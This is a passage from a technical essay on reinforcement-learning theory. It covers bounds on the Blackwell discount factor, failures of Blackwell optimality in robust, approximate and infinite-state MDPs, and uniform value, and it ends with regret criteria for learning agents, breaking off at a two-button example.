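Grand-Clément and Petrik distinguish two thresholds that other researchers had often confused. One is the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. The other, which they call the Blackwell discount factor, is the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In their example, an agent chooses once between three actions, with no rewards after the third step:

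| Rewards | Sum at γ = 0.2 | Sum at γ = 0.375 | Sum at γ = 0.75 | Sum at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 6, −8) | 0.88 | 1.125 | 0 | −1.08 |
| (0, 8/3, −16/9) | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.96 |

The first action is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards. But at γ = 0.75 the third action ties with it, so an algorithm using that γ could return the third action. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75, and any γ above it gives the right answer.

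### Bounds on the threshold

If a designer knows that the Blackwell discount factor is below some number, solving the discounted problem with that number gives a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive such a bound for every finite MDP with rational rewards and probabilities. The polynomial whose zero marks the last crossing also has a zero at γ = 1. Two different zeros of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients must be at least a certain distance apart, which depends on the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients, so the last crossing must be at least this far from 1.

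For n states, let m be a common denominator of all the rewards and probabilities, and let R be the largest absolute value of a reward's numerator. The Blackwell discount factor is then less than

1 − 1/(2N^(N/2+2) × (L+1)^N), where N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n × R × m²ⁿ × 4ⁿ.

The number of states alone is not enough to set a bound, because the choice between A and b needs only three states and its threshold can be anywhere below 1.

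Later bounds are much tighter. Gaubert and colleagues improve the estimates of both the coefficients and the distance between zeros. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, compare only policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials and makes their coefficients smaller. These comparisons are enough because any policy that isn't optimal at a given γ can be improved by changing its action in one state.

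We can apply all three bounds to the choice between 100 and 0.01. Multiplying the rewards by 100 makes them whole numbers of at most 10,000 without changing any preference.

| Source | Effective horizon that is certain to suffice |
|---|---|
| Exact threshold | 10,001 |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | about 2 × 10³⁶ |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 4,800,000 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 240,001 |

In larger worlds with chance events, even the exact threshold can be extreme. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a world in which the agent can do nothing, or take a reward of −1 to try to climb a chain of states. Each step up succeeds with probability 1/2, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. At the top, the agent receives 1 at every step forever. With 20 states, the agent needs 19 successes in a row, so about one attempt in 524,000 reaches the top. Climbing is worthwhile only if the effective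 horizon exceeds roughly 524,000 steps, and each extra state doubles this number.

Deterministic worlds are easier if only average reward matters. Gaubert and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson that a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is enough, where n is the number of states, rewards are whole numbers, and W is the largest reward. Allamigeon and colleagues show that Blackwell optimality can require far longer horizons, which in some deterministic worlds grow faster than any power of n.

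These bounds matter for computation because the simplest algorithms for discounted problems take a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/(1−γ). Linear programming avoids this because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik use it to find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time, even though 1/(1−γ) is enormous. Older methods either treat γ as an unknown symbol or work through Veinott's levels one at a time, and Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of either.

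Blackwell-optimal strategies also exist in games where two opponents each control some of the states, but it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find them. Smoothed analysis is the study of how an algorithm performs under small random changes to its input. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) takes this approach, treating the Blackwell threshold as a function of the rewards.

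### Choosing γ without knowing the threshold

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, calls any γ below the threshold myopic. By this definition, even γ = 0.9999 is myopic in the choice between 100 and 0.01.

Denis studies worlds with a distraction. The agent can stay where it is and receive a small reward r at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a state that gives a larger reward R at every step. Walking is better if γᴴR > r, so γ must exceed (r/R)^(1/H). With r = 0.01 and R = 1, this threshold is 0.63 for a walk of 10 steps, 0.955 for 100 steps and 0.995 for 1,000 steps. An agent with γ = 0.9, which Denis describes as a typical choice, stays with the small reward if the walk takes 44 steps or more.

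A designer who knows H, r and R can calculate a suitable γ, but knowing only two of them is not enough, because for any γ the designer picks, some value of the third makes that γ too low. For example, if the designer knows H and R, r could be so close to R that even a slight discount makes the walk unattractive.

Knowing the threshold may not be enough either, because just above the threshold the best policy and the alternative have nearly the same value. Denis tested this with an algorithm that, with high probability, returns a policy whose value is within a chosen tolerance of the best. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above a threshold of about 0.847 and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs produced a policy that collects the small reward, after an average of 26 billion samples. With γ = 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.1, all five produced one that collects the large reward, after about 100 billion samples.

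This is a small experiment in one artificial world, and Denis labels the paper a work in progress. The failure just above the threshold is unsurprising, since the two policies tie at the threshold. A larger γ widens the gap between them, so designers should leave a margin above the threshold. But they can't tell how large γ has to be without knowing something about the world that a learning agent has yet to discover.

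### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

In a robust MDP, the designer knows only a range for each transition probability and wants a policy that does well in the worst case. For each policy and each γ, we calculate the discounted value under the least favourable probabilities in these ranges.

Blackwell's argument still works if the probabilities for each state and action vary independently and each set of possible probabilities has finitely many corners, like a polygon. The worst case is then always at a corner. There are finitely many combinations of corners and policies, and the value of each is a ratio of polynomials, so these values still cross only finitely many times. Grand-Clément and Petrik extend their bound to this case. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proves that a Blackwell-optimal policy also exists when the uncertainty is in a set of factors that determine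 the transition probabilities.

The argument fails when the set of possible probabilities has a curved boundary. The worst case can then move to a different point each time γ changes, so a policy's worst-case value can involve infinitely many ratios of polynomials, and the worst-case values of two policies may cross infinitely often. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives a robust MDP with finitely many states and no Blackwell-optimal policy. Its set of possible probabilities is closed, bounded and convex, so neither a missing boundary point nor a gap in the set causes the failure.

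The same work finds that there is a single deterministic stationary policy that, for any ε > 0, is within ε of optimal for every γ close enough to 1. For most practical purposes this is almost as good as Blackwell optimality, although the optimal policy may keep changing as γ approaches 1, so patient agents with different discount factors may not agree on exactly what to do.

### When the agent cannot use every policy

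Naik and colleagues accept Blackwell's theorem but doubt that it helps agents in large worlds. Such an agent can't store a separate action for every state, so it has to use a more compact rule, such as a neural network, that treats many states alike. It then usually can't represent the Blackwell-optimal policy, and there may be no representable policy with the highest discounted value from every state.

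One could instead score each policy by a weighted average of its discounted values from different states. Weighting states by how much time the agent spends in them ranks policies the same way as average reward for every γ, and any weights give this ranking as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues reject the other options, which leaves average reward as the proper objective. They argue that arbitrary weights effectively put the agent in a different world with a different starting point, and that the designer has to supply them. Putting all the weight on the starting state, they argue, gives too much importance to the beginning of an endless task.

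The argument assumes that the task never ends, that policies are stationary, and that the share of time an agent spends in each state does not depend on where it starts. The last assumption often fails in worlds with irreversible choices. For example, after choosing between rewards of 100 and 0.01, the agent is stuck in a state with an average reward of either 0 or 0.01. When averages depend on the starting state, one policy can have a higher average than another from some states and a lower one from others, so average reward has the same problem as discounted value.

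The discounted value from the starting state is also a well-defined objective, since it gives every policy one number. The objection that it weights early rewards too heavily is an objection to discounting itself. That objection is reasonable if the starting state is an arbitrary moment in an endless task. But if we want to know which of two whole reward sequences is better, we have to start at the beginning.

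Naik and colleagues also claim that an objective function guarantees a best representable policy, but this requires a further condition. Suppose an agent can choose between rewards of 1 and 0 at every step, but its policies always give both actions a positive probability, as many neural networks do. The agent can always do better by choosing the reward of 1 with slightly higher probability, so there is no best policy under either average reward or discounted value. This is a minor problem, because the agent can get as close as it likes to the value of always choosing the reward of 1.

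Blackwell's argument still holds if the agent has only finitely many policies and scores them from a fixed start. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts it to this case. In its small example, two policies always succeed, but one takes fewer steps on average. A third policy succeeds less often. For every γ above a threshold, the faster of the two reliable policies is best.

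With infinitely many policies, there may be no threshold. Suppose an agent passes two junctions that it can't tell apart, so it must go straight with the same probability p at both. Turning at the first gives 0 forever. Turning at the second gives 4 per step from that step on. Going straight at both gives 0 at the second junction and 1 at every later step. The scaled discounted value is

4γp(1−p) + γ²p²,

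which is highest at p = 2/(4−γ). The best probability is 0.645 at γ = 0.9 and 0.664 at γ = 0.99. It approaches 2/3 but never reaches it, so each γ has its own best policy and none of them is Blackwell-optimal. The average reward from the first junction is 4p − 3p², which is highest at exactly 2/3. This supports Naik and colleagues' preference for average reward, since maximising it gives a single answer here and discounting doesn't. But an agent with a high γ loses very little by using 2/3.

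One practical reason Naik and colleagues give against simply choosing a high γ is that many learning algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. *Demystifying Discounting* (Naik, 2024) presents a remedy called reward centering, in which the agent estimates its average reward and subtracts it from every reward it receives.

Naik gives the example of a loop of three states that yields a reward of 3 once per lap, an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sums from the three states are about 99, 100 and 101. The agent must learn these large numbers to detect differences of about 1, and at γ = 0.999 the numbers are ten times larger. Centering removes the common part, g/(1−γ), and leaves values of about −1, 0 and 1. In his tests on three control problems, learning with centered rewards remained stable at high discount factors.

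The second reason is that the threshold depends on the world, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Naik and colleagues relate the threshold to how long actions take to have consequences, but the size of the rewards matters too. In the choice between 100 and 0.01, the reward of 0.01 starts after one step, yet the agent needs a horizon of more than 10,000 steps to prefer it. Centering makes such a horizon easier to use, but it doesn't determine how long the horizon must be.

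## What goes wrong when the world has infinitely many states?

Blackwell's theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. In an infinite world, the best plan can keep changing as γ approaches 1. It then matters whether we choose the best plan for each γ and let γ approach 1 afterwards, or take the limit first, which turns each plan's discounted value into its long-run average, and then choose. The two orders can give different answers even when every plan has a long-run average. (A plan here is a policy in a world without chance, so it produces a single reward sequence.)

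### Working first and collecting later

An agent can work without reward for any number of steps. If it stops after n steps, it receives 1 − 1/n at every later step. If it never stops, it receives nothing. This world has infinitely many states because the state has to record how long the agent has worked.

The discounted value of working n steps is γⁿ(1 − 1/n). Working one step longer multiplies this by

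γn²/(n² − 1),

which is more than 1 as long as n is below 1/√(1−γ). The agent should therefore stop at the first whole number that reaches 1/√(1−γ). If 1/√(1−γ) is itself a whole number, one further step makes no difference.

| γ | Effective horizon | Best n | Discounted value | Share of the horizon spent working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.492 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 or 11 | 0.814 | about 10% |
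| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 or 101 | 0.980 | about 1% |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 or 1,001 | 0.998 | about 0.1% |

As γ approaches 1, the best discounted value tends to 1, but the best plans get longer without bound. At any given step, every sufficiently patient agent is still working, so the limiting plan is to work forever, which earns 0.

This world has no Blackwell-optimal policy. Stopping after 10 steps, for instance, is best only for γ between about 0.988 and 0.99.

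Maximising the average directly doesn't produce a best plan either. Working n steps and then stopping gives an average reward of 1 − 1/n, so plans can come as close to 1 as we like, but none reaches it. An agent can always raise its average by working one more step before it stops. If it always does so, it never stops, which is the worst plan. A discounting agent avoids this because each further step of work also loses it some discounted reward.

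### Continuity at infinity

With rewards between 0 and 1, the first N rewards determine a plan's discounted value to within γᴺ. At a fixed γ, changes in the far future therefore have almost no effect on that value. This property is called continuity at infinity. The long-run average doesn't have it, because it depends only on the far future.

Working for 1,000 steps and working forever give the same rewards for the first 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99 their discounted values differ by 0.00004, but the average reward is 0.999 for working 1,000 steps and 0 for working forever.

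Continuity at infinity explains why a discounting agent with finitely many actions at each step has a best plan. Take a sequence of plans whose values approach the highest possible value. Infinitely many of them must share a first action, infinitely many of those must also share a second action, and so on. Together, these shared actions form a plan that matches plans arbitrarily far along the sequence for as many steps as we like, so by continuity it has the highest possible value.

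If we apply the same construction to the average in the work-then-collect world, the series is "work 1 step", "work 2 steps", "work 3 steps" and so on. Infinitely many of these plans work at the first step, infinitely many of those also work at the second, and so on, so the construction produces the plan of working forever. Its average is 0, although the averages of the plans in the series approach 1.

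Each discounted value is continuous in this sense, but the limit is not. As the effective horizon grows, two plans must agree for longer to have similar values, and for the average, no finite stretch of agreement is enough. This is also why the average violates Pitis's axiom of horizon continuity.

The work-then-collect world is still fairly harmless. An agent that accepts an average reward of 0.999 can work for 1,000 steps and then stop, and this plan is nearly optimal for every sufficiently patient agent. Other worlds have no such plan.

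### Three answers in one world

The game theorists Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin constructed a world in which the best n-step average and the best discounted value tend to different limits. The agent chooses a number k, then receives rewards of 0 for k steps, 1 for the next k steps, and 0 forever after.

An agent that cares only about the first n steps, where n is even, chooses k = n/2 and averages exactly 1/2. It can't do better, because every plan has at least as many zeros before its rewards as it has rewards. (If n is odd, the best average is slightly below 1/2.)

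The discounted value of choosing k is γᵏ − γ²ᵏ. If we write x for γᵏ, this is x − x², which has its maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/2. The agent therefore waits until about half of the discounted weight has passed, which takes 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 steps at γ = 0.999. The next quarter of the weight falls on the rewards, and the last quarter falls on the zeros that follow. An agent with a fixed end date gives those later zeros no weight, so it loses nothing to them.

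Every plan has a long-run average of 0, since all rewards after step 2k are zero. An agent that maximises this average is indifferent between all plans, including waiting forever. Using bias to break the tie doesn't help. Each plan's bias is its total reward, k, so a larger k is always better and no plan is best.

| Objective | Work-then-collect world | Lehrer–Sorin world |
|---|---|---|
| Best average over n steps, as n grows | 1 | 1/2 |
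| Best discounted value, as γ approaches 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Best long-run average of any one plan | 1, but not attained | 0 |

All three are natural readings of "maximise average reward in the limit". They don't contradict the Hardy–Littlewood theorem, which applies to one fixed sequence. For any fixed k, the running average and the discounted value both tend to 0. The other numbers appear only because the agent chooses a new k for each horizon.

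The states don't have to be counters. Oliu Barton and Vigeral study a vehicle that starts at rest on a line and can accelerate but not brake. Restated with rewards instead of costs, the vehicle earns 1 per unit of time while its position is between 1 and 2, and nothing elsewhere. Because it never slows down, it spends no more time crossing this stretch than it spent reaching it. A vehicle with a time limit accelerates very briefly and then coasts, so that it reaches position 2 just as time runs out. The limits are again 1/2 and 1/4. The vehicle's speed, which can be any positive number, however small, plays the role of k. Oliu Barton and Vigeral also describe a version with bounded positions and speeds and a continuous payoff, in which the limits still differ.

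### When averaging and discounting agree

*A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1992) also shows that if either the best n-step average or the best discounted value converges uniformly over all starting states, the other does too, and to the same limit.

Uniform convergence means that, for any margin, a single horizon is long enough to bring the value within that margin of its limit from every starting state. In a world with finitely many states, ordinary convergence implies uniform convergence, because we can take the longest horizon that any state requires.

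Convergence in the Lehrer–Sorin world is not uniform. If an agent is already collecting and has j rewards of 1 left, its average over n steps tends to 0 as n grows, whatever j is. Over 1,000 steps, the average is 0.01 if j is 10, but 1 if j is 1,000 or more. For every horizon, there are states from which the agent's average is still far above its limit.

The proof uses uniform convergence to get from a moderate γ to the limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose a plan has a high average over n steps, for a very large n. At some point along this plan, a long stretch of good rewards begins. An agent starting there with a moderate γ has a horizon that fits inside the stretch, so its discounted value is high. Under uniform convergence, this γ is close enough to 1 that the discounted value is near its limit from every state, so the limit at this point is high too. An agent at the original start can travel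 to this point, and the effect of the delay vanishes as γ approaches 1, so the limit of the best discounted value is at least as high at the start.

In the Lehrer–Sorin world, the good stretch begins after k steps. With k = 5,000 and γ = 0.99, an agent starting where that stretch begins scores almost 1, but its value falls to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the argument fails. When both limits exist, the limit of the best discounted value is never above the limit of the best n-step average, because the discounted value of any plan is a weighted average of its running averages.

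Oliu Barton and Vigeral prove the same theorem in continuous time. Khlopin's *Tauberian theorem for value functions* (2016) extends this line of work to games between two players with opposite interests.

Uniform convergence also restricts how rewards arrive over time. *Asymptotic properties of optimal trajectories in dynamic programming* (2010) proves that if the best n-step averages converge uniformly, the running average on any plan that is nearly optimal over a long horizon stays close to the limit, except during an initial stretch that is short compared with the horizon. In the work-then-collect world, an agent with 10,000 steps works for 100 and has an average of 0.970 halfway through and 0.980 at the end. In the Lehrer–Sorin world, an agent with the same horizon has earned nothing halfway through.

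Other ways of being patient can lead to still other values. *General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (Renault, 2013) allows any weights on the steps that sum to 1, and measures impatience by adding up the sizes of the changes in weight from each step to the next. The total is 1−γ for discounting and 1/n for an n-step average. An agent that ignores the first K steps and averages the next K has impatience 2/K, which tends to 0 as K grows.

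Renault lets the agent start a new round of k zeros and k ones at any time. The agent can then alternate between 0 and 1 forever. From the starting state, the best n-step average and the best discounted value both tend to 1/2, which is also the best long-run average. But for every K, an agent scored only on steps K+1 to 2K can place K ones on those steps and score 1. Renault proves that if the best values under increasingly patient weights converge uniformly, they can converge to only one function. In this world the n-step averages converge from each state, but not uniformly, so their limit can differ from the limit under other weights.

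### One plan for every long horizon

The best n-step average is what an agent can achieve when it knows n. Knowing n matters a great deal in the Lehrer–Sorin world, because choosing k = n/2 is ideal for n steps but gives an average of only 1/20 over 10n steps. An agent that doesn't know its horizon needs a plan that does well over all long horizons.

Renault's *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* defines the uniform value by two conditions. The best n-step average must converge to some number v, and for every ε > 0, some single plan must average at least v − ε over every sufficiently long horizon.

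The work-then-collect world has a uniform value of 1. With ε = 0.01, for example, the agent can work for 200 steps and then collect 0.995 per step, which gives an average of at least 0.99 over every horizon of 39,800 steps or more. A smaller ε requires more work and a longer minimum horizon, but some plan works for every ε > 0. No plan achieves ε = 0, so a uniform value doesn't guarantee an optimal plan.

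The Lehrer–Sorin world has no uniform value. The best n-step average reward tends to 1/2 as n grows, but the average reward of any fixed plan tends to 0, so the agent can't secure any fixed positive average over all long horizons.

Where a uniform value exists, much of the disagreement between patient agents disappears. As γ tends to 1, the best discounted value tends to the uniform value. For every ε > 0, some plan is within ε of the best discounted value for all γ close enough to 1. This is an approximate version of Blackwell optimality, and working 200 steps is an example of such a plan. The best value also tends to the uniform value under any weights that never increase over time, as long as the first weight tends to 0. Renault also proves that, in a world without chance, a stationary policy can get within any ε > 0 of the uniform value from a given start. If a good plan returns to the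 same state, the agent can repeat the loop if its average reward is high, and otherwise leave it out.

The converse fails, because a plan can be nearly optimal for all patient discounting agents even when there is no uniform value. We can adapt Renault's example to the sequence of alternating blocks of ones and zeros that double in length. Suppose an agent receives a constant reward equal to the upper limit of that sequence's discounted value, about 0.503, and may switch to the sequence once, at any time. Keeping the constant reward is nearly optimal for every γ close to 1. But switching immediately gives an average of about 2/3 over any horizon that ends with a block of ones. The best n-step average is therefore at least about 2/3 for arbitrarily long horizons, but no single plan achieves this over all long horizons.

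### Uniform convergence does not guarantee a uniform value

In 1987, Jean-François Mertens asked whether uniform convergence of the best n-step averages guarantees a uniform value. Lehrer and Dov Monderer found a counterexample for plans without randomisation. Monderer and Sorin then found one that holds even when plans can randomise, in *Asymptotic Properties in Dynamic Programming*.

Their agent starts with a reward ceiling of 1. It chooses a length m, receives nothing for about √m steps, and then receives the ceiling minus a small penalty δₘ at every step up to step m. If it hasn't started a new round by then, it never receives a reward again. Each new round has its own length and delay, and the penalties from earlier rounds permanently lower the ceiling.

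An agent that knows it has N steps can choose m = N. The delay then takes only 1/√N of its time, and δ_N tends to 0 as N grows, so the best N-step average tends to 1. From any later state, the best N-step average tends to that state's ceiling. The speed of convergence depends only on N, so convergence is uniform. By Lehrer and Sorin's theorem, the best discounted value therefore also tends to 1.

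An agent that doesn't know its horizon has to keep starting new rounds. Short rounds have large penalties, which soon reduce the ceiling to nothing. Long rounds have small penalties but long delays, and if a delay is much longer than all the time before it, the running average drops to almost 0.

Monderer and Sorin choose the penalties so that the agent can't avoid both problems. They set checkpoints at steps 2, 18, 104,994, about 1.2 × 10²⁰ and so on. The distance from each checkpoint to the next is the fourth power of the earlier one. A round whose length equals the ith checkpoint has a penalty of 1/i.

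The agent has a good average at a late checkpoint only if it began receiving the rewards of a new round since the previous checkpoint. If it began at or before some checkpoint c, the delay was at most c steps, so the whole round lasts at most about c² steps, which is negligible compared with the c⁴ steps to the next checkpoint. But a round whose rewards begin before the ith checkpoint has a penalty of at least 1/(i+1). Since the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... is infinite and the agent can lose at most 1 in total, there must be infinitely many checkpoints for which it doesn't begin receiving a new round's rewards in time. At those checkpoints, its average is close to 0.

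Choosing a plan at random doesn't solve this. To keep its expected average above some α > 0 at every late checkpoint, the agent needs at least some fixed positive probability of a good average at each one, so its expected penalties still add up to infinity. The highest average achievable over all long horizons with a single plan is therefore 0, although the best n-step average and the best discounted value both tend to 1.

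Some plans in this world still bring the average reward close to 1 infinitely often, but it falls back to almost 0 in between. This follows from Lehrer and Monderer's result, cited by Monderer and Sorin, that under uniform convergence the limit equals the highest achievable upper limit of the average reward. An optimistic agent that maximises the upper limit would therefore value this world at 1, while a cautious one that maximises the lower limit would value it at 0.

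The example is extreme, and it converges very slowly. The best average over 10²⁰ steps is still below 0.8. But it shows that uniform convergence alone does not guarantee that a uniform value exists.

### Conditions that restore the uniform value

An earlier result by Mertens and Abraham Neyman shows that it is sufficient for the best discounted values to converge uniformly as γ approaches 1, with finite total movement up and down along the way. Every finite world satisfies this condition.

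Renault's most general condition in *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* uses a stricter score. The agent first takes m steps whose rewards don't count, so that it can reach a good position. Its score is then the lowest of its average rewards over the next 1, 2, 3, ..., n steps. For each m and n, the best achievable score is a function of the starting state. The world has a uniform value if, for any margin above zero, these functions have a finite subset such that every function is within that margin of one in the subset at all states.

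Three conditions that are easier to check imply this one:

- The states have distances between them, and for any radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover all the states.
- States that are close together have similar rewards.
- Whatever move the agent makes from one state, it can make a move from any other state that leaves the two resulting states no further apart than before.

Under these conditions, an agent that starts near another can follow it forever and receive nearly the same reward at every step, so finitely many starting points represent all the others, much as in a finite world.

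The work-then-collect world meets all three conditions with suitable distances. We set the distance between having worked j steps and having worked n steps to |1/j − 1/n|. We use the same distance between two collecting states, and a distance of 1 between working and collecting. If two agents both work one more step, the distance between them shrinks, and if both stop, it stays the same.

Renault adapts the Lehrer–Sorin world to show why the third condition matters. The agent chooses a speed between 0 and 1, moves from position 0 to position 1 at that speed, and then stays there. It receives 1 in the middle third of the way and 0 near both ends. The best n-step average stays at or above 1/2, but the average reward of every plan tends to 0 as the number of steps grows. This world is bounded, and its rewards can vary smoothly. But an agent with a speed of 0.0001 starts out almost identical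 to one with a speed of 0, and after 5,000 steps the first is halfway along and the second hasn't moved. Neither can follow the other because their speeds are already fixed.

Renault's general condition isn't necessary for a uniform value to exist. Suppose a world offers no choices and its rewards come in slowly growing blocks, as in Jonsson and Voorneveld's example, with one 1 and one 0, then two of each, and so on. Its long-run average reward is 1/2, which is also its uniform value. But the condition fails, because if enough early steps are left out of the score, an agent can reach a run of ones of any length and score 1.

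Every MDP with finitely many states has a uniform value, even if it has infinitely many actions. Renault proves this by treating the probability distribution over states as the state of a larger deterministic world. The result also holds if the agent observes the state only imperfectly, provided it can randomise. Such an agent may have infinitely many possible beliefs about the current state, so treating its beliefs as states can turn a finite problem into an infinite one.

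With infinitely many actions, however, a finite world may have no best plan. *On the limit values in dynamic optimization* (Renault, 2011) gives an example with three states. In the starting state, the agent receives 0 and chooses a number α between 0 and 1/2. With probability α it moves to a state that gives 1 forever, with probability α² it moves to one that gives 0 forever, and otherwise it stays and chooses again. If it always uses the same α > 0, it reaches the good state with probability 1/(1+α). A smaller α raises this probability but makes the agent wait longer, on average, to leave the starting state.

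The uniform value is 1, but no plan attains it, since every positive α carries some risk and α = 0 never leaves the start. For γ close to 1, the best α is about √(1−γ) and the best discounted value is about 1 − 2√(1−γ). The best value in the work-then-collect world approaches 1 at the same rate. In both worlds, the best plan tends to one that earns nothing as γ approaches 1. Here that plan is α = 0, which earns nothing because the agent avoids all risk by never moving.

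### Large finite worlds

Real agents may only ever face finitely many states. If we cap the number of steps in these examples, the worlds become finite and Blackwell's theorem applies, but the cap then determines how patient an agent must be before the theorem describes its behaviour.

Suppose the agent in the work-then-collect world can work for at most 1,000 steps. The Blackwell-optimal policy is to work all 1,000, but this is the best plan only if the effective horizon is at least 999² (998,001) steps. Agents with shorter horizons stop working earlier, just as they would without the cap. With a cap of a million steps, the horizon must be at least about 10¹² steps.

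Suppose k can be at most a million in the Lehrer–Sorin world. The best discounted value is about 0.25 for long horizons up to about 1.4 million steps, then falls to 0.086 at ten million steps and 0.0099 at a hundred million, and its limit is 0. The best n-step average also tends to 0, so the three objectives now agree in the limit. But an agent with a horizon of 100,000 steps behaves exactly as it would in the infinite world, waiting about 69,000 steps for a reward that doesn't affect its long-run average.

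## What can a far-sighted agent aim at while it is still learning?

An agent that doesn't know its world faces infinitely many situations, even if the world has only one state. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Its best choice depends on how many times each option has given each reward so far, and these counts can grow without limit. The forum essay *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* turns any world into an MDP by treating every possible history as a state. There are infinitely many histories, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't guarantee that one policy is best for all sufficiently patient learners.

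No policy can be best in every world the agent considers possible, because finding out which option is better takes time. But we can measure how much the agent loses by having to learn, and require this loss to shrink to zero as γ approaches 1.

### Regret and families of policies

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines an agent's regret in a world as the highest expected discounted value that any policy achieves there, minus that of the agent's own policy. Both values are multiplied by 1−γ, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret does too.

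The agent may use a different policy for each discount factor γ. Such a family of policies learns a class of worlds if, in every world in the class, its regret tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. A class is learnable if some family learns it.

This test applies to families of policies and does not rank individual policies. If a family passes, it would still pass if it wasted its first thousand steps, because the loss is at most 1000(1−γ), which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. A family that behaves absurdly for every γ below 0.999999 can also pass. As with the long-run average, a fixed finite loss does not affect the result, and many different families pass.

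### Explore, then commit

A simple family of policies meets the criterion for the two options. For each m, the agent alternates between the options for m steps and then commits forever to the one that has given a reward more often.

Suppose the two options' probabilities of giving a reward differ by Δ. Half of the m trials go to the worse option. Each step has a weight of at most 1−γ, and Δ is at most 1, so exploring lowers the expected discounted reward by at most m(1−γ)/2.

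The agent may then commit to the wrong option, which costs Δ per step. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far sample averages stray, this happens with probability at most e^(−mΔ²/4). A large difference is easy to detect and a small one costs little, so the expected loss from a wrong commitment is at most about 0.86/√m, whatever Δ is. The total regret is therefore at most

m(1−γ)/2 + 0.86/√m.

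More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. They balance when m is about (1−γ)^(−2/3), and both are then of order (1−γ)^(1/3).

| Effective horizon | Steps spent exploring | Share of the horizon | Regret is at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.0014 |

Cleverer methods stop testing an option as soon as the evidence against it is clear and have lower regret, but even this crude family learns every world of this kind.

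Although the regret of these policies tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, their limit is a bad policy. At any step, say the millionth, every agent with γ close enough to 1 is still exploring. The limiting policy therefore alternates between the two options forever, never using what it learns, and loses Δ/2 per step on average. The same thing happened in the work-then-collect world, where the limiting plan was to work forever.

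### One policy for every discount factor

The agent can avoid this by exploring less over time. Suppose that around step t it explores on about one step in t^(1/3), and otherwise chooses the option that has done better so far. At step 1,000,000 it explores on one step in a hundred, and it has explored about 15,000 times.

This policy doesn't use γ. Around step t, the loss from exploration is at most about 0.5/t^(1/3), and the loss from mistakes about the better option is at most about 0.7/t^(1/3). With discount weighting, these losses give a regret of at most about 1.6(1−γ)^(1/3), compared with a bound of 1.36(1−γ)^(1/3) for the agent given γ in advance. With an effective horizon of a million steps, the two bounds are 0.016 and 0.014.

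The policy does well at every large γ without being exactly optimal at any. It returns to the worse option infinitely often, while an agent with a fixed γ would stop once another test was likely to lose more reward than it gained. In this respect the policy resembles the plans that secure a uniform value, except that it has to work in many possible worlds.

Computer scientists call an algorithm of this kind "anytime", because its guarantee doesn't depend on a horizon set in advance. It gives a learning agent something to aim at without having to choose γ, but that aim isn't unique. Exploring on one step in t^(1/4) or one in t^(1/2) also drives regret to 0, only more slowly.

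### What Bayesian agents learn

A Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to each world it considers possible and picks the policy with the highest expected discounted value under that prior. For a fixed γ, this is an ordinary objective. But Hutter recalls that at any γ below 1, such an agent can get stuck with the worse of two options.

Suppose option A pays 0.6 at every step. Option B pays either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, and a single try reveals which. The agent gives B a probability p of being good. Trying B once and keeping it if it pays is worth

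p + (1−p) × 0.6γ,

while staying with A is worth 0.6. If p is 0.1, the agent tries B only if γ is above about 0.93. An agent with γ = 0.9 never tries it, and if B happens to be good, its regret is 0.4. For any γ, the agent gets stuck if p is small enough.

But if p stays fixed, the agent tries B once γ is high enough. Its regret is then 0 if B is good and 0.6(1−γ) if B is bad, so it tends to 0 in both worlds as γ approaches 1. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* proves more generally that Bayesian agents learn any learnable countable class of worlds, provided their prior gives every world in the class a positive probability.

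To see why, suppose that in a world with prior probability 0.1, the Bayesian agents have a regret of at least 0.2 at values of γ arbitrarily close to 1. Their average regret over the prior is then at least 0.02 at those values. But the class is learnable, so some other family of policies has a regret that tends to 0 in every world as γ tends to 1, and its average regret also tends to 0. At some γ, this family therefore has a lower average regret than the Bayesian agents, and so a higher expected value under the prior. This is a contradiction, because the Bayesian agents maximise that expected value by definition.

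### Two buttons

All of these guarantees assume the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose instead that it faces two buttons, A and B, and receives no reward until it presses one. The first press is final. One button gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other gives 0 forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which before pressing.

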